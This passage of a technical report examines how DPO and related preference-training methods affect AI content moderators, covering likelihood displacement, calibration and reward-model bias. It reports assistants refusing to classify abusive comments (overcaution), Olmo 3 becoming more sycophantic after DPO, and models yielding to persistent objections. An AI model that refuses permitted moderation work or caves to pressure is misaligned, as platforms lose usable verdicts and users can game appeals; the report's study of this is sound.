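A platform that lets the model act alone above 95% would now send the comment with the 60–40 split to a person. This works only if the data contain the conflicting votes or the model can pool votes from similar comments. When each comment has a single vote, IPO sets the same target for a borderline insult as for a death threat. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises this uniform target and instead strengthens the training signal on pairs of nearly equal quality and weakens it on clear ones.

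IPO's target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proved that IPO can reach zero loss on a pair and still rank the rejected answer higher, if the reference model favours that answer strongly enough. With β at 0.5, for example, perfect IPO training on a vote for removal would raise the probability of "remove" only from 20% to 40%, so the model would still keep the comment.

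Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not use language models in their experiments. How far a real moderator overshoots depends on when its developer stops training. Treating its probabilities as confidence would be unwise without checking them against held-out votes.

### When the preferred answer loses probability

As Lambert points out, the preferred answer can lose probability during DPO training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they found that the lost probability can go to an answer with the opposite meaning.

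A real model chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary, not just "remove" and "keep", and Razin and colleagues found displacement even with one-token answers. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement and trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as "yes".

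The cause is how a model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector, called the hidden state, and scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing that token's vector with the hidden state. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. In a simplified example, tokens differ only in how negative they are, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is −1, so training moves the hidden state away from negativity. For one unit of movement, the score of "Never" falls by 2 and that of "No" by 1, while the score of "Yes" rises by 1. This lowers the loss by widening the gap between "No" and "Never", but it also makes "Yes" more likely.

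The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as better. If both responses were refusals or neither was, a reward model picked the winner. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. These were the models' own responses, so training a model on its own answers does not prevent displacement.

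Razin and colleagues devised the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score to find the harmful pairs. For each answer, they add up the hidden states the model produces while reading it. The score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred answer's sum, and it is higher when the model represents the two answers similarly. On two public preference datasets, groups of pairs with higher scores caused larger falls in the preferred answers' probability. Overlap in the answers' wording predicted these falls poorly. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an SFT term to the loss also raised the refusal rate, but by less.

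For a moderator, the risky pairs are those whose answers reach the same verdict. A developer who wants better explanations might collect hundreds of pairs such as "Remove: this insults another user" over "Remove: this is rude". By this mechanism, training on them could make the model keep more insults. These experiments didn't include a moderator, so the size of the risk is unknown. Pairs with opposite verdicts should be safer, since pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower CHES scores. A developer can easily check for the problem by tracking the probability of the preferred answers themselves and how often the model removes comments.

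### Answers missing from the data

Many developers train on pairs that other models wrote, which may not include what their own model tends to write. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that, for an idealised model, DPO leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if no comparison includes it. In a real network, answers share parameters, so the probability does change, as it did for "Yes" above, but nothing in the loss ensures that it changes in the right direction.

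They also derived what DPO converges to when the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two distributions:

trained(y | x) ∝ ref(y | x) · (preferred(y | x)/rejected(y | x))^(1/β)

Here preferred(y | x) and rejected(y | x) are the frequencies of answer y among the winning and losing answers to prompt x. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the reference model cancels out and DPO reproduces the distribution of preferred answers. A model trained this way can hardly become much better than those answers.

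Their experiments supported this. Improving the preferred answers consistently improved the model, whereas changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. The model also improved when they raised the quality of both answers and kept the gap between them constant. This conflicts with Olmo 3's "delta learning", which relies on the gap. Olmo 3's success doesn't settle the question, because many of its preferred answers came from a fairly large model and were probably good in absolute terms too.

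Online DPO can fill such gaps with the model's own new answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) supports this in theory, finding that frequent high-quality answers strengthen the training signal. But Pan, Cai and colleagues showed that when only the rejected answers are new, online DPO essentially becomes SFT on the fixed preferred answers. Any larger benefit would have to come from new preferred answers. The Apertus developers used new answers for both, which may be why online DPO improved their smaller model's instruction following when fixed pairs did not.

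Reinforcement learning also trains on fresh answers, and Pan, Cai and colleagues cite earlier findings that poor or mismatched data hurt DPO more than PPO. The comparison is less clear when RLHF's reward model cannot represent what people value, or when the language model that DPO trains directly cannot represent the best policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows in theory that RLHF and DPO behave differently depending on which limitation applies, and that they differ in how efficiently they learn from limited data. Its experiments used only small models. Many moderators are small too, because they have to process every message cheaply, so results from large chat models may not predict which method suits them.

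Developers can also choose their pairs more carefully. For *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences* (2024), Bernardelle and Demartini trained a 7-billion-parameter model on growing portions of three datasets. More data generally helped, but unevenly, and performance dipped markedly at 60% of the combined data. Training on the combined set of about 84,000 pairs improved the model by up to 19 percentage points, measured as its share of wins against the original model minus its share of losses. No single dataset improved it by more than 9 points. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the largest dataset made up three quarters of the total.

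Fewer pairs can also be enough. In *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025) kept only the pairs where the reference model gave the two answers very different probabilities per token, whichever answer it favoured. Llama-3-8B scored 7.8 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality that GPT-4 grades, when trained on 31% of the pairs, and 7.4 when trained on all of them. Two other models gained at most 0.17 points, and Mistral 7B gained almost nothing when the researchers kept only half the data.

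These results suggest building a moderator's pairs from the model's own verdicts on comments from its platform, with a good answer in every pair. That is difficult for cases the model never gets right, because it can't produce the good answer without help. A developer could borrow the method that worked for Index SLM's refusals, showing the model the correct verdict and asking it to write the good answer with an explanation. Someone would still need to check the explanation, since a model can write a plausible reason for almost any verdict.

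### When both answers are acceptable

Moderators often face two acceptable answers. Two replies to an angry user may be equally good, or the rules may support either verdict. DPO's data format can't record a tie, so developers usually discard such pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs with similar responses.

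Chen and colleagues tested the effect of keeping ties in DPO's training data. A model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie, in which the slightly better one counted as the winner. Adding the ties made the translations worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. For a true 50–50 preference, the optimum is to leave the ratio between the two answers' probabilities as it was in the reference model, so the ties, which were half of the training data, discouraged the model from changing.

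Dropping ties also has a drawback. A DPO model trained only on clear pairs usually showed a near-certain preference for one of two tied translations. When the researchers used the model's implicit rewards to sort new pairs into wins and ties, they correctly classified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties.

Their repair replaces the Bradley-Terry model with one that allows ties. In the version by Rao and Kupper, from 1967, evaluators declare a winner only if they notice a difference:

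P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B) − α)

The probability of a tie is one minus the two answers' chances of winning. Chen and colleagues set α to log 3, so that two equal answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward gap of 1.39 in A's favour means that A wins 80% of the time and B 20%. With ties allowed, the same gap means that A wins 57% of the time, B wins 8%, and they tie 35%. A model trained with this loss recognised 72% of ties and about 75% of clear pairs. Its translations were about as good as those of a DPO model trained on clear pairs, and it stayed closer to the reference model.

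A tie in the training data preserves the moderator's existing leaning, though, rather than making it neutral. If the SFT model gives "remove" a probability of 90% on a case where the rules support either verdict, the tie trains it to stay at 90%. This at least avoids training it away from a defensible answer. An audit like O'Herlihy and Català's could identify these cases, since they used a checker to look for decisions that the rules left open.

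Tie-aware training might also have helped in the refusal experiment. In most of its pairs, the two responses were nearly tied and a reward model had picked the winner. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they chose the winners at random. A tie-aware loss produces no gradient on a tied pair at the start of training, when both implicit rewards are zero. Nobody has yet shown that such a loss prevents displacement, as Chen and colleagues tested only translation and summarisation.

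### Pooling groups that disagree

A tie can also result from two groups holding firm, opposite views. Suppose 60% of a platform's evaluators belong to group A, in which 90% would remove a certain kind of joke, and 40% belong to group B, in which 20% would. Together, 62% vote for removal. With an even reference and β at 1, the optimal DPO model removes these jokes 62% of the time, which is too rarely for group A and far too often for group B. With β at 0.1, it removes them 99% of the time, even though 80% of group B would keep them.

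The result also depends on who the platform recruited. If 40% of the evaluators came from group A and 60% from group B, 48% of the votes would be for removal. With β at 0.1, the model would remove the jokes only 31% of the time, even though no evaluator had changed their mind.

The formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues, which doesn't require evaluators to share one reward scale, shows why more data of the same kind would not help. Without a shared scale, DPO in effect maximises the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears among the winners and how often it appears among the losers. That ratio depends on the particular mix of voters and pairs in the data, and it need not match any group's values.

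Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe several repairs. EM-DPO infers the different types of preference in the data and learns how to respond to each. MinMax-DPO then looks for a single policy that minimises the largest regret of any group. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) instead minimises the loss of the group that is worst off. (Its abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement-learning method.)

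In the example, the simplest form of the worst-group approach leaves the model at the reference model's 50%. Moving towards "remove" raises group B's loss and moving towards "keep" raises group A's, so the larger of the two losses is smallest when the model doesn't move. The same happens whenever two groups lean in opposite directions. This is reasonable if the platform passes uncertain cases to people, but less so if it has to decide automatically, because the decision then depends on the reference model's existing tendencies. All methods that rely on known groups also require the platform to record who voted, and a dataset with one majority label per comment lacks that information.

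### Learning from approval and disapproval

Moderation rarely produces comparisons. A supervisor upholds or overturns a decision, and a user marks a reply as helpful or unhelpful. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single marks of this kind. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

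Let r be an answer's implicit reward divided by β. KTO compares it with a reference point z₀, the average of r over the model's own answers. The loss for one answer is

approved: λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

disapproved: λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)))

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much approved and disapproved answers count. Training lifts approved answers above the reference point, z₀, and pushes disapproved ones below it. If the model changes a lot without learning what made an answer good, z₀ also rises and cancels the gain. Computing z₀ exactly would require generating many answers, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with another prompt's answer. This estimate is biased but takes little compute.

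The weights can correct for unequal numbers of marks. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that λ_D times the number of approved answers is 1 to 1.5 times as large as λ_U times the number of disapproved answers. For the model in the first section, whose verdicts matched the human labels on 85 of 100 comments, this means weighting each wrong verdict about 4 to 6 times as heavily as a correct one. They add that tasks such as preventing toxicity may call for even more weight on the disapproved answers.

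In the researchers' experiments, KTO did as well as or better than DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though they made its data by splitting preference pairs into separate approved and disapproved answers. One model scored 53.5% on a school mathematics test with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. Mistral-7B, trained with KTO on one answer per prompt, which reduced the data by 72%, beat the comparison answers 63% of the time. With DPO on full pairs, it beat them 60% of the time, but the margins of error overlap. Llama-7B trained with KTO still outperformed its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded 90% of the approved answers. *MR-Align* (2025) applied KTO to factual accuracy and credited it with robustness to unequal numbers of labels.

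KTO also treats errors in the data differently from DPO, which gives nearly its full weight to a pair that the model orders very wrongly. KTO's weight shrinks at both extremes. For an approved answer, it drops from 0.25 at the reference point to 0.007 when β(r − z₀) is −5. This helps if the answer was approved by mistake. But if the answer is a correct verdict on a hard case that the model has yet to learn, KTO gives little weight to what a moderator most needs to practise. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest a lower β and more passes over the data. They expect DPO to work better than KTO when preference pairs contain little noise or contradiction.

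KTO does not resolve disagreement between groups, either. When preferences contradict each other and the weights are equal, its update favours the majority's answer, which Ethayarajh and colleagues say conflicts with many theories of fairness. It is also unclear whether KTO avoids likelihood displacement, since they report that too high a learning rate can lower the implicit rewards of both approved and disapproved answers.

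A platform's records also need some conversion before KTO can use them. A log entry such as "comment removed" is a mark on the user's comment, while KTO needs a mark on the model's verdict or reply. The developer can have the model judge old comments and approve the verdicts that match the log, but these approvals add no information beyond the original labels. Successful appeals against the model's own decisions are closer to what KTO needs, though they exist only for decisions that someone contested.

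## General-purpose aligned assistants used as moderators

The cheapest way to get an AI moderator is to put a site's rules in the prompt of an existing chat assistant. No published experiment appears to isolate DPO's effect on a model's judgment of harmful content, so the evidence comes from commercial assistants, less controlled before-and-after comparisons, and experiments on other tasks.

### What assistants do well

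An assistant can work from rules in plain language, so a policy change only requires a new prompt, whereas a conventional classifier must be retrained on new labels. A student thesis at Delft, *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations*, compared definitions of hate speech from laws, platform policies and an academic framework. The two models it tested generally followed the legal and platform definitions more closely than the academic ones, though the fit varied by model.

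Assistants can also explain their verdicts. *LLM-Mod* (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the rules of several Reddit communities and asked it to judge 744 posts. The model typically gave a verdict and a justification that cited the rule. Reasoning before the verdict sometimes improves it. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's F1 on detecting harmful prompts from 70% to 78% but barely improved GPT-4's.

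A model can give a fluent justification for a wrong decision. In *LLM-Mod*, GPT-3.5 approved 92.3% of the acceptable posts but caught only 43.1% of the violations. One community requires users to post views they hold themselves and to explain their reasoning. GPT-3.5 approved a post that reported a friend's opinion about running, and its justification was that the poster had explained the reasoning well. The test was hard because the researchers chose violations that keyword filters would miss, and they wrote three quarters of them themselves or with ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date.

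### Refusing to classify

Preference data for chat often contains pairs in which a refusal beats a harmful answer. A moderation prompt can look like a harmful request, because it includes the abuse that the model has to judge, and the assistant may refuse to process it. Liu and colleagues ran into this when they compared their guard model with five assistants on detecting harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals:

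| Assistant | Requests rejected | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24.75% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.81% | 73.7% |
| o1-preview | 39.84% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.53% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.92% | 60.9% |

They scored each rejection as a verdict of "harmful", or as "refusal" in the third task. The effect on F1 depends on the share of violations in the test. The moderator from the first section caught 15 of 20 violations and wrongly flagged 10 of 80 acceptable comments, for an F1 of 0.67. Suppose it refused to judge a fifth of each group, and would have judged those comments as accurately as the rest. Leaving the refusals out would keep F1 at 0.67. If they counted as flags, it would catch 16 violations but wrongly flag 24 acceptable comments. Recall would rise from 0.75 to 0.80, but precision would fall from 0.60 to 0.40 and F1 to 0.53. If 80 of the 100 comments were violations,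 counting refusals as flags would raise F1 slightly, from 0.84 to 0.85.

All 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would score 100%, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. On ToxicChat, where most prompts are harmless, Claude scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 70%. Refusals probably explain part of that difference, but Liu and colleagues do not report how many of them were for harmless prompts. A high rejection rate doesn't guarantee a low score, since Gemini rejected almost as many requests as Claude and had the best average of the five models.

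A refusal can serve as a flag. *Optimus* (2025) uses LLaMA-2-Chat's refusals to detect toxic text, and its best versions reached an average F1 of 90.3%. But a refusal is a poor moderation decision because it doesn't identify the rule or give the user a reason. A platform could send refused comments to human moderators instead. It would probably send a smaller share than the table suggests, since safety benchmarks contain far more harmful text than an ordinary comment section. Some rejections may also come from a separate filter in the provider's system rather than from the model's preference training.

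All five assistants are old, and comparable figures for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. The nearest recent evidence comes from a rewriting task. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to remove the toxicity from offensive posts while keeping their meaning. The models included GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B, so most were not new either. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and dataset. These rates include responses that rewrote the post but added a moral lecture, so outright refusals were rarer.

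Refusals also varied by topic. Posts about nationality made up 1.63 times as large a share of the refusals as of the data, and posts about religion 1.49 times, while the figure for posts about gender and sex was 0.81. A platform that relied on such a model would get the least help with abuse aimed at particular groups. Im and colleagues cut refusals from 11.78% to 1.09% by translating the English posts into Chinese, rewriting them in Chinese and translating them back. The model was therefore probably reacting more to the wording than to the harm in the request.

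### Flagging too much or too little

An assistant that does answer can still react to the wrong features. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found that language models focused too much on sensitive groups when detecting implicit hate speech, which made them oversensitive. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues separated swearing from hatefulness and found that models did worse on both harmless swearing and hate without swear words. A moderator that made these errors would punish a user for swearing at a football result and miss a politely worded slur.

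GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake in *LLM-Mod*, when it flagged a pun about working "8 hours gay" instead of eight hours straight. It reversed its decision after a researcher replied that the joke was not discriminatory. That was the right outcome, but if an assistant gives way whenever someone objects, users can win appeals just by persisting. DPO may make this worse, since Olmo 3 became much more sycophantic after its DPO stage.

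More preference training does not always mean more flags, however. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three open 7-billion-parameter models on labelled tweets. Zephyr, one of the early models that made DPO popular, had the heaviest preference training of the three. These are the error rates with a plain prompt:

| Task | Model | Harmful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
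| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Zephyr missed nearly three quarters of the offensive tweets, while the other two labelled more than half of the harmless tweets in the first task as hate speech. The models also differ in pretraining, data and other training, so Kotte does not attribute this pattern to preference optimisation. Still, the pattern counts against the idea that preference training always makes a model overcautious.

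Zephyr's hate-speech result also shows how an overall figure can mislead. Its error rates imply that it missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the other 285. These errors cancelled out, so it correctly estimated that 43% of the tweets were hateful, even though more than a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. A platform that checked only the total number of removals would not have noticed the errors.

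Kotte tried three other prompts. One stressed safety and fairness, another presented the model as a labelling function rather than an assistant, and the third let it reason before labelling. Reasoning cut the share of hateful tweets that Zephyr missed to 20.2% but slightly raised it for Mistral and Qwen. None of the prompts fixed the errors across models, and Mistral still labelled at least 65% of the tweets as hateful under every prompt.

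The choice of system changes what users may post, even when the rule stays the same. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran identical test sentences through seven moderation systems (Annenberg School for Communication, *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*). The systems agreed more about statements on race, gender and sexual orientation than about those on class, education or personal interests. Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to find hate speech, and GPT-4o was among the most restrained.

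### Unreliable confidence

In the two-verdict example, DPO's optimum turned a 60–40 split into near certainty. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) looked for overconfidence in the language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct after training it in three ways on the same data, which covered seven tasks including reading comprehension, news classification and school mathematics.

The evaluation used two measures of how reliable the model's confidence was. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 95% confident in a group of answers and gets 80% of them right, the gap for that group is 0.15.

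| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

DPO nearly matched SFT on accuracy, but its calibration error was more than three times as large. The task most similar to a remove-or-keep verdict was BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. There, accuracy was 89.3% with SFT and 89.2% with DPO, but calibration error was 0.013 with SFT and 0.105 with DPO.

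This is the cleanest comparison of DPO with SFT on classification, but it does not quite show that DPO makes a model's confidence unreliable. Calibration error fell during DPO, which Xie and colleagues attribute to better accuracy, and AUROC fell only slightly. The original model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and its confidence was poor before DPO. The experiment also didn't test cases where people disagree, because its tasks had correct answers.

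The difference matters in practice when an operator sets a confidence threshold. Xie and colleagues let a model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased lookups from 25% to 31% of questions for the original model, and from 1.6% to 83.5% for the model with SFT. They did not run this test on the DPO model. If a moderator behaved like the original model, changing the threshold would give the platform very little control over how many comments went to human reviewers.

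Asking an assistant how sure it is may not help. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, found that models detecting hate speech were so overconfident that their stated certainty was unreliable. A short round of SFT after preference training or reinforcement learning, which Xie and colleagues recommend, may work better. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also proposes fine-tuning to improve calibration. With either approach, the developer would need to check the result on the platform's own comments.

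### Reward models that penalise frank explanations

Preference training can also affect what a moderator will write. Some hateful jokes contain no slur but depend on a stereotype, for example that members of a certain race don't work. An explanation that calls such a joke "potentially insensitive" is polite but doesn't tell the user what was wrong with it. A good explanation has to name the stereotype, but Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) argue in *HARM* that reward models tuned for general safety penalise explanations that do so.

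Vecchi and colleagues started with 30,899 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, in which people had recorded whether each post was offensive, which group it targeted and what stereotype it implied. Four language models each wrote three explanations of every post, 370,788 in all. For the first explanation, the model was given only the post. For the second it was also given the offensiveness rating, and for the third the group and the stereotype as well. Vecchi and colleagues expected the explanations to improve with more information.

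Existing reward models usually ranked the explanation informed only by the rating above the one informed by the stereotype. ArmoRM, which scores text on attributes such as helpfulness, truthfulness and safety, ranked the stereotype-informed explanation higher in 28% of pairs. The reward model URM did so in 23%, and language models acting as judges did so in 11% on average. Explanations that automatic detectors rated as less offensive also tended to receive higher rewards, and sanitised explanations received rewards 37% higher on average.

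HARM (Hate-Aware Reward Model) keeps ArmoRM's attribute scores but learns new weights for them. One small component specialises in offensive posts, another specialises in inoffensive ones, and a third sets how much each contributes. Vecchi and colleagues trained these components with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of explanations, treating the one written with more information as preferred. HARM ranked the stereotype-informed explanation above the rating-informed one in 79% of pairs, compared with 28% for ArmoRM.

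That gain measures agreement with the researchers' assumed order, and people agreed with that order only weakly. In a check on 200 sets of explanations, crowdworkers ranked the three explanations in each set by how faithfully they explained the post. On average they preferred explanations written with more information, and the differences were statistically significant. But for offensive posts they chose the stereotype-informed explanation over the rating-informed one only 59% of the time, and gave the full expected order only 21% of the time, compared with 17% for random ranking. If the two models' choices were unrelated to which pairs divided the crowdworkers, HARM would agree with the crowdworkers on about 55% of pairs and ArmoRM on about 46%. That would still be an improvement, but much smaller than the one from 28% to 79%.

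The finding about existing reward models matters for DPO because developers now often let a model choose the preferred answers. If a developer used ArmoRM to choose between these explanations, most of the pairs would train the moderator to avoid naming the stereotype. Vecchi and colleagues have not yet used HARM to train a model that writes explanations, so it is unknown whether training with HARM would improve them.

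### Before and after alignment

Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Granite on detecting harmful answers. The tuned versions generally did better, and the tuned Granite reached about 79% accuracy on two of the datasets. The tuned Mistral had F1 scores of only 12% to 38% because it flagged very few answers, though it was usually right when it did. The researchers prompted the tuned models with a role and a definition of the risk, but gave the base models a single short instruction. Even with identical prompts, the comparison would not have separated the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

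Selvaganapathy and Nasim compared ordinary aligned models with "uncensored" ones, which have minimal safety alignment. The aligned models judged hate speech more accurately, at 69.0% against 64.1%, although some people expect uncensored models to be more objective. An earlier version of the paper, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025), put the aligned models at 78.7%, so their advantage is less certain than it first looked. In the published version, the researchers caution that the results describe aligned models as deployed and do not isolate the effect of safety alignment.

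The aligned models also changed their verdicts less when the prompt gave them a political persona. This is useful if the platform wants consistent decisions, but it could be a problem for a community whose norms differ from the developer's. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), overall accuracy stayed stable across personas, but models labelled more content as hateful when given personas from the lower left of a two-axis map of political views.

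*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) is the only comparison that examines a DPO stage separately, but it does not concern moderation. The study tested Olmo 3.1 32B after each training stage by asking whether its internal computations had been disturbed, and it included control questions with no correct answer. After DPO, the model answered "No" more often to both kinds of question. In signal detection terms, DPO raised the model's criterion, the amount of evidence required for a "Yes", without reducing its ability to tell disturbed from undisturbed computations.

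If the same shift occurs in moderation, its effect would depend on how the operator words the prompt. A model that leans towards "No" would remove fewer borderline comments when asked "Does this break the rule?" and more when asked "Is this acceptable?". A developer could test this fairly easily, because Olmo's SFT and DPO versions are both available. They would give both versions the same labelled comments and prompts, ask each question both ways, and count refusals separately.

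## GuardReasoner: DPO on the cases a safety classifier finds hard

GuardReasoner, the guard model that Liu and colleagues compared with five commercial assistants, is one of the few moderators whose developers measured it both before and after DPO. It reads a user's prompt to a chatbot and the chatbot's answer, writes out its reasoning, and then judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer refuses the request. All of its preference pairs were built from known labels, so its results are evidence about DPO in that setting, not about training on evaluators' preferences.

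### From labels to preference pairs

Liu and colleagues started with 127,544 labelled examples from four public datasets, about two thirds of them from WildGuardTrain. The labels gave verdicts but no reasons, so the researchers showed GPT-4o each example with its correct labels and had it write the steps leading to them. They then used SFT to train three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (1B, 3B and 8B), to reproduce both the reasoning and the verdicts.

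Next, the trained model judged each training example again several times, with enough randomness to vary its outputs. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked front door without a key, and the label says the prompt is harmless. In one output, the model reasons that people often lock themselves out and calls the prompt harmless. In three others, it reasons about burglary and calls the prompt harmful. The researchers kept examples like this one, which the model had judged both correctly and incorrectly. They randomly picked one correct output from each example as the preferred answer and one incorrect output as the rejected answer.

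The most useful examples are those the model gets right only some of the time, because it has little left to learn from those it always gets right and produces no correct output to prefer for those it always gets wrong. To find more of these examples, Liu and colleagues trained three further models on different parts of the data and added pairs from their outputs. This produced about 23,000 pairs for the 1B model, 14,000 for the 3B model and 15,000 for the 8B model.

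GuardReasoner picks the preferred output in each pair only by whether its verdict matches the label, so a correct verdict is preferred even when its argument is poor and the incorrect output's argument is careful. No pair contains two explanations of the same correct verdict.

### The weight on hard examples

Liu and colleagues call their method hard-sample DPO. It multiplies the ordinary DPO loss for each pair by a weight, α:

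loss = −α · log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻))

α = 1 + N(wrong − right)

Here y⁺ is the correct output, y⁻ is the incorrect one, and s is the implicit reward. "Wrong" and "right" are the numbers of incorrect and correct outputs for that example, and N rescales their difference to between −0.2 and 0.2.

The paper does not give the number of outputs per example or the exact rescaling, so the figures here assume four outputs and a linear scale. The question about the locked door had three wrong outputs and one right one, a difference of 2. That is the largest difference possible when at least one of four outputs is right, so N is 0.2 and α is 1.2. An example with two wrong outputs and two right ones gets a weight of 1, and one with a single wrong output gets 0.8. The hardest examples count one and a half times as much as the easiest. These weights stay fixed, unlike the weight inside DPO's own gradient,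 which changes as the model learns.

However, an output counts as wrong whenever it contradicts the label. If the label is mistaken, an example that the model usually judges correctly will look hard, and its pair will get extra weight. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, selected difficult examples more cautiously. They also sampled several outputs, four per example, but counted an example as difficult only if two or three were correct. This excludes the mostly wrong examples, to which GuardReasoner gives the most weight.

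### What DPO added

Liu and colleagues tested each stage of training on 13 benchmarks. These are the average F1 scores over the three tasks, in per cent:

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on labels from WildGuardTrain | 74.32 | 73.61 | 78.89 |
| SFT on labels from all four datasets | 74.71 | 72.74 | 67.48 |
| SFT on labels and reasoning | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |
| Then DPO on the model's own outputs | 81.53 | 82.15 | 83.59 |
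| Then DPO with other models' outputs added | 81.98 | 82.61 | 84.04 |

The full DPO stage added 0.97 points to the 1B model, 0.67 to the 3B model and 0.70 to the 8B model. About 0.45 points of each gain came from adding the other models' outputs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of the pairs, though the number of pairs also increased.

The reasoning data made a much bigger difference. It added 6.3, 9.2 and 15.9 points, respectively, compared with SFT on the labels from all four datasets. The last figure overstates the benefit, because mixing the datasets had badly damaged the 8B model's ability to detect refusals. Reasoning added 4.5 points over the better of the two label-only versions of the 8B model, still more than six times as much as DPO. With reasoning and no DPO, that model scored higher than WildGuard, the best competing guard model, which scored 81.96.

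The gains were also uneven across tasks:

| Model | Task | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Harmful prompts | 78.57 | 77.18 |
| | Harmful answers | 78.46 | 79.78 |
| | Refusals | 85.99 | 88.97 |
| 3B | Harmful prompts | 80.00 | 80.80 |
| | Harmful answers | 79.30 | 80.75 |
| | Refusals | 86.51 | 86.28 |
| 8B | Harmful prompts | 80.35 | 81.09 |
| | Harmful answers | 80.03 | 80.97 |
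| | Refusals | 89.64 | 90.06 |

After DPO, the 1B model was worse at judging prompts, the task closest to moderating users' messages. Its average score over prompts and answers stayed at 78.5, so its overall gain came entirely from detecting refusals. Liu and colleagues report that its F1 rose by 10.42 points on one refusal benchmark of 499 examples. Given how they average the scores, that benchmark alone accounts for more than three quarters of the overall gain. The two larger models improved on both prompts and answers, by about a point on average.

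Differences this small are hard to separate from chance. In the paper's main results, what should be the same 1B model averages 81.75 instead of 81.98, and scores 79.06 instead of 79.78 on harmful answers. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, which would show how much scores vary when the method stays the same. Still, all three averages rose, which makes a small real benefit more likely than not.

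### Supervised loss inside the DPO stage

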